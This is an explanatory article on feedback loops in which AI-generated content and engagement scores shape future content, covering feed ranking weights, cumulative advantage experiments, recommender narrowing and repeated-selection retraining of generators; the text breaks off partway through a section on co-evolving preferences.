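# Feedback loops in which AI makes content and engagement scores decide what is made next

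## The parts of the loop and how closed it is

A content feedback loop is a repeating process in which people or software make content, the content receives scores, and the scores affect what is made next. Newspapers that watched their sales figures ran a slow version of this loop. Online platforms run it much faster because software records every click and can reorder a page within minutes. Since the early 2020s, software has also been able to make the content. Language models write posts, product pages and advertisements, image and video models illustrate them, and other AI systems decide who sees the result. Such a loop can run with very little human work, and small differences in score can grow from round to round.

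The loop has four parts. The generator is the AI system that produces the text, images, video or audio. The rater scores this content, and can be people who click, a model that predicts clicks, or an AI judge, which is a language model set up to grade content. The ranker is the system that uses the scores to decide what appears and in what order. The audience is whoever the content reaches, usually people but sometimes other software. One party can hold two of these roles, as when readers become raters by clicking.

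Exposure is how often an item is shown to an audience. An engagement signal is a recorded response, such as a click, vote or share, that is used as a score. If two posts each have 500 likes, but one was shown 1,000 times and the other a million times, the first was liked far more often per showing.

### One post, one round

Suppose a bakery asks a language model for a short post about its new rye loaf and publishes the text on its Facebook page. The post enters a recommender system, the software that selects and orders items for each user. *Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), a guide for policymakers and product designers, divides this work into four stages. Moderation removes items that break the platform's rules. Candidate generation makes a quick, rough selection from a pool that can contain billions of items. Ranking gives each remaining candidate a numeric score for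 one particular user. Re-ranking adjusts the order for other purposes, for instance to avoid a run of items from the same source.

Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system*, a public description updated in June 2026, shows how this works for someone who follows the bakery. The system gathers posts from that person's friends, groups and pages, and a lightweight model cuts them to about 500. Other models predict how the person will respond to each post. The system turns the predictions into a relevance score, sorts the posts by it, and mixes formats so that several videos do not appear in a row.

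Some followers see the rye loaf post near the top of their feed, while others never scroll far enough to see it. Facebook records who stopped, commented or scrolled past, and its models use such records to make their next predictions. The bakery's owner sees some of the same numbers. If the rye post drew more comments than last week's croissant post, the owner may ask the language model for another like it, which starts a second round.

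### What can serve as a score

Many different numbers can serve as the rater. Some record what an audience did, some estimate what it will do, and some rate the content itself.

| Signal | What it records | Where the number comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Views | How often an item appeared | Observed; mostly a measure of exposure |
| Clicks | A decision to open the item | Observed afterwards, predicted beforehand |
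| Watch time | Seconds spent on the item | Observed afterwards, predicted beforehand |
| Votes and likes | Approval or disapproval | Observed or predicted; AI agents can also cast them |
| Citations | A link or reference from another page or answer | Observed by counting; in AI search, a language model picks what to cite |
| Search position | Place in a list of results | Produced by a ranker from other scores |
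| Quality grades | Informativeness, toxicity, likelihood of spam | Human raters, models trained on their labels, fixed rules or an AI judge |

Platforms have no engagement data for posts they haven't shown, including new ones, so they fill the gap with predictions. Meta's *Instagram Feed AI system* lists several, including the chance that a user will skip a post, how long they will spend on it, and the chance that they will send it to someone in a direct message.

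A post's past exposure can affect these predictions. On Facebook, a post's position in the feed is one input to the prediction that a user will scroll past it, and the number of comments on the post is an input to a related prediction. A model given the position can learn how much of a response is due to placement. Using the comment count, however, makes past popularity directly affect the next score. Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system*, which covers posts from accounts a user may not follow, includes a measure of how often people like a creator's posts relative to how often those posts have appeared. This ratio roughly separates response from exposure, although a post at the top of a feed still has an advantage over one at the bottom.

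Citations and search position belong in the list because they can also influence what is made next, though they are not engagement in the narrow sense of readers enjoying a page. A page that ranks high or collects citations reaches more readers, so its publisher has a reason to produce more pages like it.

### The weighted feed score

A ranker with several predictions for each post has to combine them into one number. The usual method is a weighted sum:

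score = (weight of a like × predicted probability of a like) + (weight of a reply × predicted probability of a reply) + … and so on for every action.

Each probability is specific to one viewer and one post, and the platform sets each weight. For example, a platform could compare two posts on two actions, giving a like a weight of 1 and a reply a weight of 10.

| | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Score |
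|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.20 |
| Post B | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.05 + 0.40 = 0.45 |

Post B ranks higher, although the viewer is only half as likely to like it. Its chance of a like is 0.05 lower than post A's and its chance of a reply is 0.03 higher, so it leads only when the weight on a reply is more than about 1.7 times the weight on a like.

Weighting a reply ten times as heavily as a like is realistic. The social network X, formerly Twitter, has published much of the code behind its "For You" feed, and describes a post's final score as a weighted combination of predicted engagements. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) reported the first release of the current code in January. In May, X (2026) added a pre-trained model and a script that selects and ranks posts from end to end. The weights followed on 13 August, according to a TechCrunch report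 quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies* (Hutchinson, 2026) relays the main ones: 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost, about 4 for a follow, about 5 for a reply and about 20 for a share made by copying the post's link. With the August weights for likes and replies, post A scores 0.10 and post B scores 0.225, so B still ranks higher.

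Some weights are negative and much larger in magnitude. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, Mick used an AI model to help examine the early December 2026 release and found weights of 0.708 for a like and −55.72 for "not interested". With those weights, a predicted chance of about 0.13% that the viewer will press "not interested" cancels out a 10% chance of a like.

*A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog's walk-through of the code, explains that X's ranking weights multiply predicted probabilities for a single viewer. The formula contains no count of likes or reports already received. A claim that spread after the August release, that one report from a user wiped out 468 likes, was therefore mistaken. It came from dividing 234, the size of the negative weight for a report, by 0.5, the weight for a like. Reports are rare, so their predicted probability is tiny and needs a large weight to affect the ranking.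 Past responses can still affect ranking on X in other ways, such as through the data the model learns from.

In the August code, X made further adjustments after computing the sum. It multiplied the scores of posts from accounts the viewer did not follow by 0.75. A second post by the same author kept 62.5% of its score, and a third kept 43.75%. One little-seen post from a small account could move up to around fifteenth place, and a further step spread out similar posts. From a few thousand candidates, X kept 50 and showed 35.

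Outsiders can't easily tell how closely the public code matches the running system. Messing's *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm?* called the ranking code Twitter first released in 2023 "highly redacted" and incomplete. Researchers who spoke to Engadget for *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) had similar doubts about the January code, and commenters on Slashdot pointed out in August that nobody outside the company can check which version is live. The weights also change. By Mick's count, the weight for "not interested" has had five different values since August. The general form of the score is better established, since Moehring and colleagues describe the same weighted sum as the traditional design across the industry. They also describe a newer design, in which a neural network learns to predict a single value for each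 post. This design still reflects the platform's preferences, because staff assign a value to each kind of past action and the network learns from those values.

### Three routes from a score to the next round

A score can affect the next round by changing what the audience sees, what producers choose to make, or the generator itself.

The exposure route changes only the order of posts. Post B appears more often than post A, so it has more chances to collect replies. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes X's feed as taking engagement as a proxy for interest and serving more of the same. This route needs no new content, so it would keep running for a while on old posts if everyone stopped publishing.

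On the producer route, people read or guess at the scores and adjust what they make. Moehring and colleagues note that creators ask followers to like a post or send a message because they believe the ranking rewards it, and that retailers give contest entries in return for reviews. Four days after X released the weights in August, Hutchinson's article was presenting them to social media managers as a guide to posting. The generator does not have to change. The bakery's owner writes a different prompt ("end with a question"), and the same language model produces a different post.

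Platforms can counter producers who try to game their rankings. Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* warned in 2023 that people might use a published formula to do this. X now has an AI judge, built on its Grok model, that labels posts that fish for replies, shares or clicks. X says its ranker ignores predicted replies when scoring posts labeled as fishing for replies. In the worked example, this would cut post B's score from 0.45 to 0.05 and put post A on top. Mick thinks the rule is already in force but could not confirm it because the final switch is missing from the public code.

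The generator route changes the AI system that does the writing, through either training or retrieval. In training, a developer adjusts the model's internal parameters, using high-scoring items as examples or the scores as a reward. The same prompt then gives a different result for every user of the model. In retrieval-augmented generation, a language model fetches documents and then writes from them. Its parameters stay fixed, but scores determine which documents it fetches, and a page can shape the answer for as long as it keeps a better search position.

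All three can run together. If the rye post does well, more people see it, the owner asks for similar posts, and the post may later turn up in a training set.

### Degrees of closure

In a closed loop, scores given to content change what producers make or what the audience sees next, and little new input comes from outside. How closed a loop is depends on who produces the content, who rates it, and how much input comes from outside.

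A human writer can report a flood or a football result that appears nowhere in the system's earlier output, which a generator working only from that output cannot do. Among raters, people are the most open to outside information, since their tastes change and they have knowledge the system lacks. A model that predicts clicks is less open, because it keeps applying the tastes it learned from people until someone retrains it on newer responses. An AI judge can be less open still, since it may use no audience responses at all. Developers can also add outside input by mixing reference data (data from outside the loop, usually human-made) into each round of training. Staff decisions are another outside input, such as when X's engineers raise the penalty for "not interested".

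A loop with a human audience can be fairly open in its ratings but quite closed in what gets rated. Each click is a new human judgment, but people can click only on items that the ranker displays. If a feed never offers long essays, its click records contain no evidence that anyone would read them, however many people click.

A Facebook feed with some AI-written posts is somewhere in the middle, since both humans and models produce the content and mostly humans respond to it. Moltbook, a social network where AI agents both post and vote, is much closer to the closed end, though people can still instruct the agents.

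A headline test is a borderline case. An editor writes two headlines, shows each to half the readers for an hour, and keeps the one with more clicks. The score changes what readers see, but the process ends there, so it becomes a loop only if the result affects later headlines. Even then the loop stays open, because a person writes the headlines, people click on them, and the next day's news comes from outside the loop.

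Meta has used the generator route by training one of its advertising text generators on past clicks. The loop begins only when the model's own advertisements run, collect clicks and supply the data for the next version. A single training run on old advertisements by human writers is not enough. The loop is only partly closed because real people still do the rating, but it closes further as the model's advertisements replace human ones in the training data.

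A model that grades its own drafts is both generator and rater. If it writes five drafts, delivers the best and discards the rest, it has only made a selection, like the editor. If it repeatedly revises the best draft, or a developer trains it on the highest-graded drafts, the loop is about as closed as it can be, and the original request may be its only outside input. The grading is then not an independent check on the writing, so a fault the model cannot detect in its own work can pass every round.

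The last case is an AI-written page that an AI search engine cites in an answer. Although software both wrote and chose the page, the citation creates a feedback loop only if it makes the page easier to find next time, prompts the publisher to make more such pages, or puts the page's claims into new AI-written pages that the search engine later fetches. How closed the loop is then depends on how much of what the search engine fetches still comes from people with something new to report.

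## How early exposure becomes lasting popularity

A lucky start can lead to lasting popularity. If a platform happens to show one of two equally good posts more often in the first hour, that post collects more likes, and its higher score leads the platform to show it even more. Sociologists call this process cumulative advantage.

### Two colors in an urn

The Pólya urn, a standard model in probability theory, produces cumulative advantage without any difference in quality. An urn starts with one red ball and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back, and adds another ball of the same color. Each color stands for a post, and each draw stands for a reader who responds to one of the two. The more responses a post already has, the more likely it is to get the next one. Five draws might go like this:

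| Draw | Urn before the draw | Chance of red | Ball drawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 red, 1 blue | 1/2 | Red |
| 2 | 2 red, 1 blue | 2/3 | Red |
| 3 | 3 red, 1 blue | 3/4 | Blue |
| 4 | 3 red, 2 blue | 3/5 | Red |
| 5 | 4 red, 2 blue | 2/3 | Red |

The urn now holds five red balls and two blue ones, so red has a 71% share. At the start, the same run with the colors swapped was just as likely.

Lopsided results are common. The chance of three reds in the first three draws is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/4. Two reds and a blue can come in three orders, each with probability 1/12, so that result also has a chance of 1/4. In longer runs too, every possible split is equally likely. After 98 draws the urn holds 100 balls, and the number of red ones is equally likely to be anything from 1 to 99. In about 20% of runs, one color ends up with at least 90 of the 100 balls. A fair coin tossed 98 times would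 practically never give such an uneven result.

Early draws matter most. In the example, the first added ball moves red's share from 50% to 67%, while a ball added to an urn of 100 moves it by less than one percentage point. Red's share therefore settles near a stable value in each urn, but nobody can know that value beforehand. If the first ball drawn is red, red ends up ahead in the long run three times out of four.

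A small difference in quality changes the result slowly. Suppose the urn gains a ball only when the reader likes the post, which happens 11% of the time for red and 10% of the time for blue. Almost all the balls will eventually be red, but blue's count still grows roughly as red's count raised to the power 10/11. Luck aside, red leads by nearly two to one when it has 1,000 balls and blue has about 530, and by three and a half to one when it has a million and blue has about 285,000.

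### Citations and links

Scientists studied cumulative advantage in their own profession long before social media. In 1968 the sociologist Robert Merton described how famous scientists receive more credit than obscure ones for similar work. The historian of science Derek de Solla Price modeled the idea mathematically in 1976, with a paper's chance of a new citation rising with the number it already has. Unlike the simple urn, his model keeps adding new papers, and it produces a few papers with a great many citations and many with hardly any. Albert-László Barabási and Réka Albert applied a similar rule to networks in 1999 and called it preferential attachment. Under their rule, a new page or person is more likely to link to one that already has many links.

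Gautheron, Marjieh and colleagues (2026), in *Popularity Feedback Constrains Innovation in Cultural Markets*, cite this work for the claim that scientists prefer to cite papers that are already highly cited. Citation counts alone can't prove this, because a good paper would collect citations early and late, leaving much the same record, even if nobody looked at the count. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers have to give items popularity they did not earn, or let the same items start over several times.

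### Eight histories for the same songs

In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) measured how popular the same songs became in separate groups of listeners. Their website, Music Lab, offered 48 songs by unknown bands to 14,341 participants, most of whom came from a site for teenagers. Participants could listen to a song, rate it and then download it. Some saw only the names of the bands and songs. The others also saw how often earlier participants had downloaded each song. The researchers randomly divided this larger group into eight "worlds", each with its own download counts starting at zero.

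The experiment had two versions. In one, the songs appeared in a grid, in a random order for each participant, so the download counts were the only sign of popularity. In the other, people in the eight worlds saw a single column with the most downloaded song at the top. Downloads were more unequal in each of the eight worlds than among people who chose independently, and the sorted column produced more inequality than the grid. The hits also differed between worlds, and a song's share of downloads varied more from world to world than between random halves of the independent group.

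The researchers measured each song's quality by its share of downloads among people who could not see the counts. Better songs still did better on average. The best rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

### One extra vote

Another way to separate popularity from quality is to assign popularity at random. Muchnik, Aral and Taylor did this on a working news site in *Social influence bias* (2013). Some comments started with an artificial upvote, some with an artificial downvote, and some with neither, according to the review article *A Cultural Evolution Approach to Digital Media*. MIT News reports that the experiment lasted five months and covered 101,281 comments.

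The first person to see a comment with the extra upvote was 32% more likely to upvote it than the first person to see an untreated comment. This is a relative increase, so a 5% chance would become 6.6%. By the end of the experiment, the upvoted comments had average ratings 25% higher than the untreated ones. The researchers had assigned the votes at random, so better writing could not explain the gap.

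The forum post *Meta: social influence bias and the karma system* points out that the site did not sort comments by popularity. The extra vote therefore changed a comment's displayed score but not its position. On a site that ranks by score, the same vote would also give the comment more exposure, so the effect would probably be larger.

Comments given an artificial downvote attracted more downvotes, but also enough additional upvotes to offset them. The artificial upvote affected comments on politics, business, and culture and society, but not those on economics, IT, "fun" and general news. Duncan Watts, one of the Music Lab researchers, asked in the MIT News article whether the tilt toward positive votes was specific to this site.

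An extra upvote might work by changing people's opinions, or by drawing in voters who were going to be positive anyway. Taylor (2013), one of the experimenters, reports in the blog post *Science paper on Social Influence Bias* that the researchers found little evidence that the votes attracted different types of voter. They did find that the same groups of users gave a larger proportion of upvotes, so at least part of the effect was a change of opinion.

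### When a bad start corrects itself

An early lead does not always last. According to *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* (van de Rijt, 2019), an inferior option can stay ahead only if the chance that the next person picks it is at least as high as its share of past choices. In a Pólya urn the two are always equal, so any lead can persist. When people give some weight to their own taste, the chance that they pick the inferior option falls below its share. Suppose 15% of people would choose option A on their own, but 95% of the first choosers happened to pick it. If the next people go halfway between their own taste and the crowd's choices, 55% of them choose A. Its share falls, so later people see a smaller majority and the lead shrinks further.

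The Music Lab data fit this account fairly well. Van de Rijt split each world's downloads into an earlier and a later half and compared the ranking of songs in each half with their ranking by quality. The correlation was higher in the later half in 15 of the 16 worlds. In the grid version it rose from 0.57–0.69 to 0.73–0.81, about the level that people choosing independently would have produced. It rose less in the sorted column, where it fell slightly in one world. Popularity can therefore exaggerate the gaps between songs for a long time while their order gradually gets closer to their order by quality.

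In *Leading the Herd Astray*, an experiment with 12,207 participants, Salganik and Watts (2008) reversed the songs' popularity ranking partway through, so that the least popular song appeared to be the most popular. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time. Van de Rijt's reanalysis found that the better songs were recovering, but the experiment stopped before the recovery was complete. In the later half, the best song beat the worst by 99 downloads to 58 in one world, but only by 75 to 74 in the other.

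Van de Rijt then ran an experiment long enough to see the final outcome. Its 5,068 participants answered seven questions, each a choice between two options, such as pictures, pieces of music or candidates. Each question started with a false count that gave about 93% of the votes to the option fewer people preferred when choosing on their own. About half of the first 100 people chose that option. As more people answered, its lead disappeared and the better-liked option won on all seven questions.

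A further group of about 550 participants faced a different rule, under which exposure depended on popularity. The software picked two earlier choices at random for each participant. If both were for the same option, the software recorded another choice for it automatically, and the participant never got to choose. Only if the two differed did the participant see both options. If a is option A's current share and q is the fraction of people who pick A when they see both, then

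chance that the next choice is A = a² + 2a(1 − a)q.

When q is exactly one half, this equals a, and the process behaves like the urn. When q is above one half, A's share keeps growing, even if most people would have rejected A without seeing the vote counts. This happened on two of the seven questions. On the question about environmental ideas, 31% of people chose A without popularity information, and 55% chose it under the new rule. On the question about elections, the figures were 40% and 54%. The 54% is close enough to one half that chance could explain it. Even so, correction was clearly less certain when popularity controlled which options people saw than in the main experiment, where people could see both options and corrected the false lead every time.

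Most feeds and charts lie somewhere between these two designs. Van de Rijt points out that adjacent songs in a sorted list get nearly equal exposure, so a better song has a chance to overtake the one just above it. When a feed shows only 35 posts out of thousands, the posts it leaves out don't get that chance.

### Rankers that learn from their own choices

A recommender system that learns from clicks gets data only on the items it shows. Suppose two new posts, A and B, both have a true click rate of 10%, and the system shows each one to 20 people. By luck, A gets three clicks and B gets one, so the system estimates their click rates at 15% and 5%. If it always shows the post with the higher estimate, the next 1,000 readers all see A. The estimate for A falls to about 10%, which is accurate but still twice the estimate for B. The estimate for B stays at 5% because nobody sees B, so there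 are no new data to correct it. The same thing could happen even if B were the better post, with a true rate of 12%.

Real rankers can prevent this by making predictions for unseen posts. But they learn to make these predictions from earlier rounds of exposure, so the predictions are least reliable for the kinds of post they rarely showed.

Researchers have mostly studied this loop in simulations. Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2018), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, simulated recommenders that retrain on behavior they have already influenced. Users came to behave more alike than their tastes justified, and benefited no more from what they consumed. Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, modeled users whose interests change in response to what they see. In practice,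 it is easy to confuse a person's interests becoming more extreme with the system narrowing what it offers, and their model separated the two.

Those simulations came before recommenders built on language-model techniques. *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compares newer and older designs in a simulation called RecLoop. The older type scores every item and picks the highest. The newer type, called a "generative recommender", gives every item a short sequence of codes, generates a new sequence one code at a time, and looks up the item that matches. It still chooses among existing items and, despite its name, doesn't create content.

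The simulation used Amazon data on office products (4,905 users and 2,420 items) and toys (19,412 users and 11,924 items). In each of 15 rounds, the recommender offered each user five items, a language model playing that user picked one, and the recommender retrained on the picks. The table below shows concentration as a Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all items get equal exposure and approaches 1 when a few items get nearly all of it. Overlap is the number of items two users' lists share, divided by the number that appear on either list.

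| Recommender | Method | Exposure Gini for toys, first to last round | Final overlap, office products | Final overlap, toys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SASRec | Scores items | 0.598 to 0.907 | 0.223 | 0.050 |
| Mamba4Rec | Scores items | 0.569 to 0.760 | 0.138 | 0.037 |
| TIGER | Generates codes | 0.933 to 0.970 | 0.108 | 0.014 |
| OneRec | Generates codes | 0.903 to 0.916 | 0.064 | 0.057 |

Concentration rose in all four systems. For office products, the final Gini values ranged from 0.966 to 0.993. The value would be 0.993 if 17 of the 2,420 products shared all the exposure equally.

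Yang and colleagues conclude that generative recommenders generally narrow less, and their figures for office products support this. The figures for toys are more mixed. In that category, both generative systems were already highly concentrated in the first round, so they had little room to get worse, and OneRec ended with more overlap between users than either of the older systems. Generative recommenders can also narrow in a way that the list of items only partly shows. TIGER identifies each item by a series of codes, the first of which selects a broad group of items. For office products, the ten most common first codes covered 27% of its recommendations in the first round and 87% in the last, so the recommendations became concentrated in fewer groups.

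The simulated users are the weak point of this evidence. The researchers did not check the language model's choices against real shoppers' choices, and they ran each setup only once. The simulated user also had to pick one of the five items every time. A real shopper can close the page, which signals to the system that the whole selection was poor.

### When a model writes part of the data

In RecLoop, the language model only simulates the user. Language models can also supply a recommender with data by writing user profiles or predicting which items users would like. *EchoTrace* (Park, Lee and Lee, 2026) followed such systems through five periods of retraining on data about films, books and local businesses. The main test unrealistically assumed that users consumed everything the system recommended, and the researchers describe it as a stress test.

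Of the three systems tested, two used a language model to prepare data. In all three datasets, both recommended items that were more popular than those users had consumed, and this bias grew over the five periods. In the third system, a language model recommended items directly, and the bias stayed about level or fell slightly at first. This may be because 4% of its film recommendations and 13% of its business recommendations were for items that did not exist.

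In the written profiles, the language model also guessed film viewers' occupations incorrectly 93% of the time. It often gave "film critic", which was not an occupation in the data. The error rate was still above 93% in later periods. Retraining could not correct the mistake because the films a person clicks on are very weak evidence of their job.

Park and colleagues also examined which item in a user's history the third system weighted most heavily when making a new recommendation. For 86% to 92% of users, that item was one the system had recommended earlier. This is partly unavoidable, because the system's own recommendations made up a growing part of each history. When the researchers replaced half of those recommendations with items that people had actually consumed, the figure fell to between 45% and 65%. For films, accuracy, measured as the share of users' actual choices that the system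 recommended, fell by up to 6% over the five periods in the stress test but rose by 24% when half the recommendations were replaced.

### Position in search results

A search engine can also keep a page near the top because it already ranks there. People click results near the top partly because of their placement, an effect called position bias. If 30% of searchers click a page in first place and 5% click the same page in fifth place, raw click counts make it look six times better in first place. An engine that treats clicks as a measure of quality without correcting for position will keep the page where it is. Links can have a similar effect over a longer period, because writers tend to link to pages they have found, and they find the pages that rank well.

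In the early 2000s, researchers disagreed about how much this mattered. Cho and Roy argued in *Impact of Search Engines on Page Popularity* (2004) that search engines entrench already popular pages. In their model, a new page took far longer to gain an audience when people found pages through a search engine that ranked them by popularity than when they followed links from page to page.

In *Topical Interests and the Mitigation of Search Engine Bias*, Fortunato, Flammini and colleagues (2006) compared websites' traffic with the number of links pointing to them and came to the opposite conclusion. Popular sites received less traffic than they would have if people had followed links at random. They attributed this to the variety of things people search for. A page about repairing old accordions may have few links but still come first when someone searches for that topic. Popularity then determines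 only the order of pages that match the same query.

The two results are partly compatible. Cho and Roy studied how a new page fares against established rivals, while Fortunato and colleagues measured how traffic was spread across the whole web. A new page about a common subject may be stuck behind older ones even if search sends plenty of people to obscure pages about rare subjects. A general-interest feed lacks this way of directing people to obscure pages, since its users do not type a query.

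### How much is simply taste

If most people like the same few things, those things will dominate even without feedback. Click records can't separate taste from exposure, but experiments that hide popularity from some participants can estimate how much each contributes.

Gautheron and colleagues ran an experiment with 1,008 people and 128 separate collections of small black-and-white images. Each participant saw up to 12 images, chose one, changed between 1 and 24 of its 256 pixels, and added the new version to the collection. In half the collections, participants could also see how often earlier people had chosen each image. The Gini coefficient for how often people chose an image was 0.61 without this information and 0.69 with it.

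Chance accounts for much of both figures. Only about 12 people saw each image, and the average image was chosen about once, so random choices alone would give a Gini of roughly 0.5. Differences between the images added about 0.11 to that baseline, and the popularity counts added another 0.08. Taste therefore mattered somewhat more than popularity in this experiment. Gautheron and colleagues modeled how people chose and found that following popularity mostly replaced random picks, while the influence of the images themselves hardly changed.

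Popularity can also be useful information about quality. In an experiment on large public Facebook pages, *Discussion quality diffuses in the digital public square* (2017) compared sorting comments by date with sorting them by other users' reactions. When comments were sorted by reactions, people saw better comments and wrote better replies. In another experiment, *Taming the Unpredictability of Cultural Markets with Social Influence*, by Abeliuk, Berbeglia and colleagues, found that social influence does not have to make success unpredictable. The bias toward popular content may be weak on some platforms. Gautheron and colleagues note that earlier studies found no evidence of it on Twitter.

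Taste is part of the explanation, but exposure can affect taste. In the voting experiment, a single random upvote changed how people judged a comment. A platform that measures its users' tastes after months of ranked feeds is partly measuring the effects of its own ranking. Visible popularity can also influence what people make. In the image experiment, participants who saw the counts changed fewer pixels and were less likely to turn an image into something fundamentally different.

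## How repeated selection changes what a generator produces

In repeated selection, a generator produces candidates, a developer retrains it on those that scored well, and the cycle repeats. This process changes the generator itself, unlike cumulative advantage, which changes which existing posts people see.

Midjourney, an image generator, produces four images per request, and the user picks one to enlarge. JourneyDB, a dataset for training image models, includes only the enlarged images. A developer who trains on JourneyDB therefore trains on images that users chose over three others, although the dataset contains no scores or rejected images. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) built a mathematical model of this process in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, and much of the later theory extends their model.

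### One round of selection

Each round of the model has three steps:

1. The generator produces K candidates independently.
2. A rater keeps one of them, with a probability proportional to e^r(x), where r(x) is the score of item x.
3. The developer retrains the generator on a large number of items kept in this way.

The exponential gives every item a positive selection weight, even if its score is negative. It also turns a fixed difference in score into a fixed ratio of weights, so an extra 0.69 points always doubles an item's weight. The higher-scoring item is usually, but not always, selected.

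Suppose 10% of a generator's posts are provocative, the rest are calm, and a provocative post has twice the weight of a calm one. With K = 2, both candidates are provocative in 1% of pairs, and exactly one is provocative in 18%. The provocative post wins two-thirds of the mixed pairs, or 12% of all pairs. Provocative posts therefore make up 1% + 12% = 13% of what the rater keeps, and the retrained generator produces them 13% of the time. With four candidates, as on Midjourney, the figure is 15%.

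### The limit for many candidates

The formula becomes simple when K is large. Let p(x) be the share of item x in the generator's output. A batch of K candidates then contains about K × p(x) copies of x, with a combined weight of K × p(x) × e^r(x). The weight of the whole batch is close to K × W, where W is the average of e^r over the current output. Dividing one by the other gives the chance that the kept item is x. If retraining reproduces the kept items exactly, this is also the item's new share:

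new p(x) = p(x) × e^r(x) / W.

Each round multiplies every item's share by its weight and rescales the shares so they add up to 1. In the example, the ratio of provocative to calm posts starts at 1 to 9 and doubles every round. After one round it is 2 to 9, or 18% provocative, and after three rounds it is 8 to 9, or 47%.

| Rounds | Large K | K = 2 | Large K, half reference data |
|---|---|---|---|
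| 0 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 18% | 13% | 14% |
| 3 | 47% | 21% | 20% |
| 5 | 78% | 34% | 23% |
| 10 | 99% | 73% | 25% |

Fewer candidates slow the process, because no item's share can grow more than K-fold in a round and many batches contain no provocative post. The large-K formula works well even with a moderate number of candidates. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) analyzes the same selection step and proves that the average score approaches its limit with an error of order 1/K. In the example, this bound puts the first-round share with 50 candidates within 0.3 percentage points of the 18% limit.

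### Why repeated selection resembles preference training

Ferbach and colleagues point out that this process has the same result as a common way of training chatbots. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a developer adjusts a model to maximize

average score − β × (distance from the original model).

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The number β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original model. The best solution gives each item a share proportional to p₀(x) × e^(r(x)/β), where p₀(x) is its original share.

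With large K, each round of selection multiplies the share of x by a factor proportional to e^r(x), so after t rounds the share is proportional to p₀(x) × e^(t × r(x)). Preference training with penalty strength β gives the same result when β = 1/t. For example, three rounds of selection and preference training with a penalty strength of one third both bring the provocative share to 47%.

A developer doing preference training chooses β, the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model, and can stop when the model has moved far enough. In a content loop, each further round of retraining on popular posts has the effect of weakening that penalty, even if nobody has chosen a β and the developer considers the retraining routine.

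### Rising scores and shrinking variety

Selection needs differences in score to work on. In the large-K limit, the average weight W rises in each round by exactly

variance of e^r / W.

In the example, W starts at 1.10 and the variance is 0.09, so W rises to 1.18. The gains are largest in the middle rounds, when provocative and calm posts are both common. They shrink once nearly every post is provocative. For any K, Ferbach and colleagues prove a lower bound on the gain:

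new average of e^r ≥ old average of e^r + ((K − 1)/K) × variance of e^r / e^r_max,

where r_max is the highest score available at the start. The bound concerns the average of e^r, not the average of r itself. Since the average can't rise forever, the variance has to fall to zero.

Repeated selection concentrates output on the highest-scoring items that the original generator could produce. As t grows, p_t(x) approaches p₀(x) restricted to items with r(x) = r_max and rescaled to add up to 1. The original generator must give those items a positive probability, but it can be tiny. In the example, calm posts disappear. Provocative posts that all have the same score keep their original proportions to one another because selection favors none of them over the others.

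Ferbach and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, such as airplanes, cats and trucks. They trained an image generator on 50,000 of the photographs. In each round it produced 50,000 new images, and selection kept 2,500 for retraining. When the score was a separate classifier's estimate of how likely an image was to show an airplane, the output collapsed to airplanes over ten rounds.

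They then tried a seemingly neutral score, the classifier's confidence in whichever class it chose for the image. Classifiers are more confident about some classes than others, and the class shares grew more and more uneven. Content scores such as "clear" or "well written" could have the same side effect if high scores are easier to earn on some subjects.

### How reference data changes the end point

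Mixing reference data into each round prevents a complete takeover. If α is the share of reference data and p_ref(x) is the share of item x within it, the large-K update becomes

new p(x) = α × p_ref(x) + (1 − α) × p(x) × e^r(x) / W.

Suppose half of each round's data is reference data in which provocative posts keep their original 10% share. The provocative share of the combined data then settles at 25% instead of returning to 10%. Selection alone would raise the share from 25% to 40%, and averaging that with the reference data's 10% gives 25% again.

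By the same formula, the provocative share settles at 82% when reference data makes up one tenth of the mix and at 11% when it makes up nine tenths. A developer who adds a little human writing to each round may therefore avoid total collapse but still end up with a very different generator.

In another CIFAR-10 run by Ferbach and colleagues, real photographs made up two thirds of each round's data. The ten classes kept roughly equal shares, while the average confidence score rose and then leveled off. The worked example shows the same pattern, with some gain in score and most of the variety preserved.

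Reference data also makes the outcome less sensitive to tiny differences in score. Without it, two kinds of post with equal weights and equal shares would stay at 50% each. If one kind had 1% more weight, it would eventually take over completely, although its lead would double only about every 70 rounds. Zhao, Fu and Pham (2025), in *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation*, prove that this kind of instability is general without reference data. They also prove that a reference share above 1 − 1/K, where K is the number of candidates, guarantees a single, stable end state. That is more than half for two candidates and more than three quarters for four. This threshold is often higher than necessary. With only two kinds of post, any amount of reference data containing both gives a single end state.

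### Tastes that follow the output

So far the scores have stayed fixed, but people's tastes can change with what they see. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, October 2026) adds this to the model. It represents each item as a list of numbers for features such as topic or style, and the audience's taste as a list of the same length. An item scores higher the better its features match the taste. After each round, the taste moves a fraction β of the way toward the average features of the new output (this β is unrelated to the penalty above).

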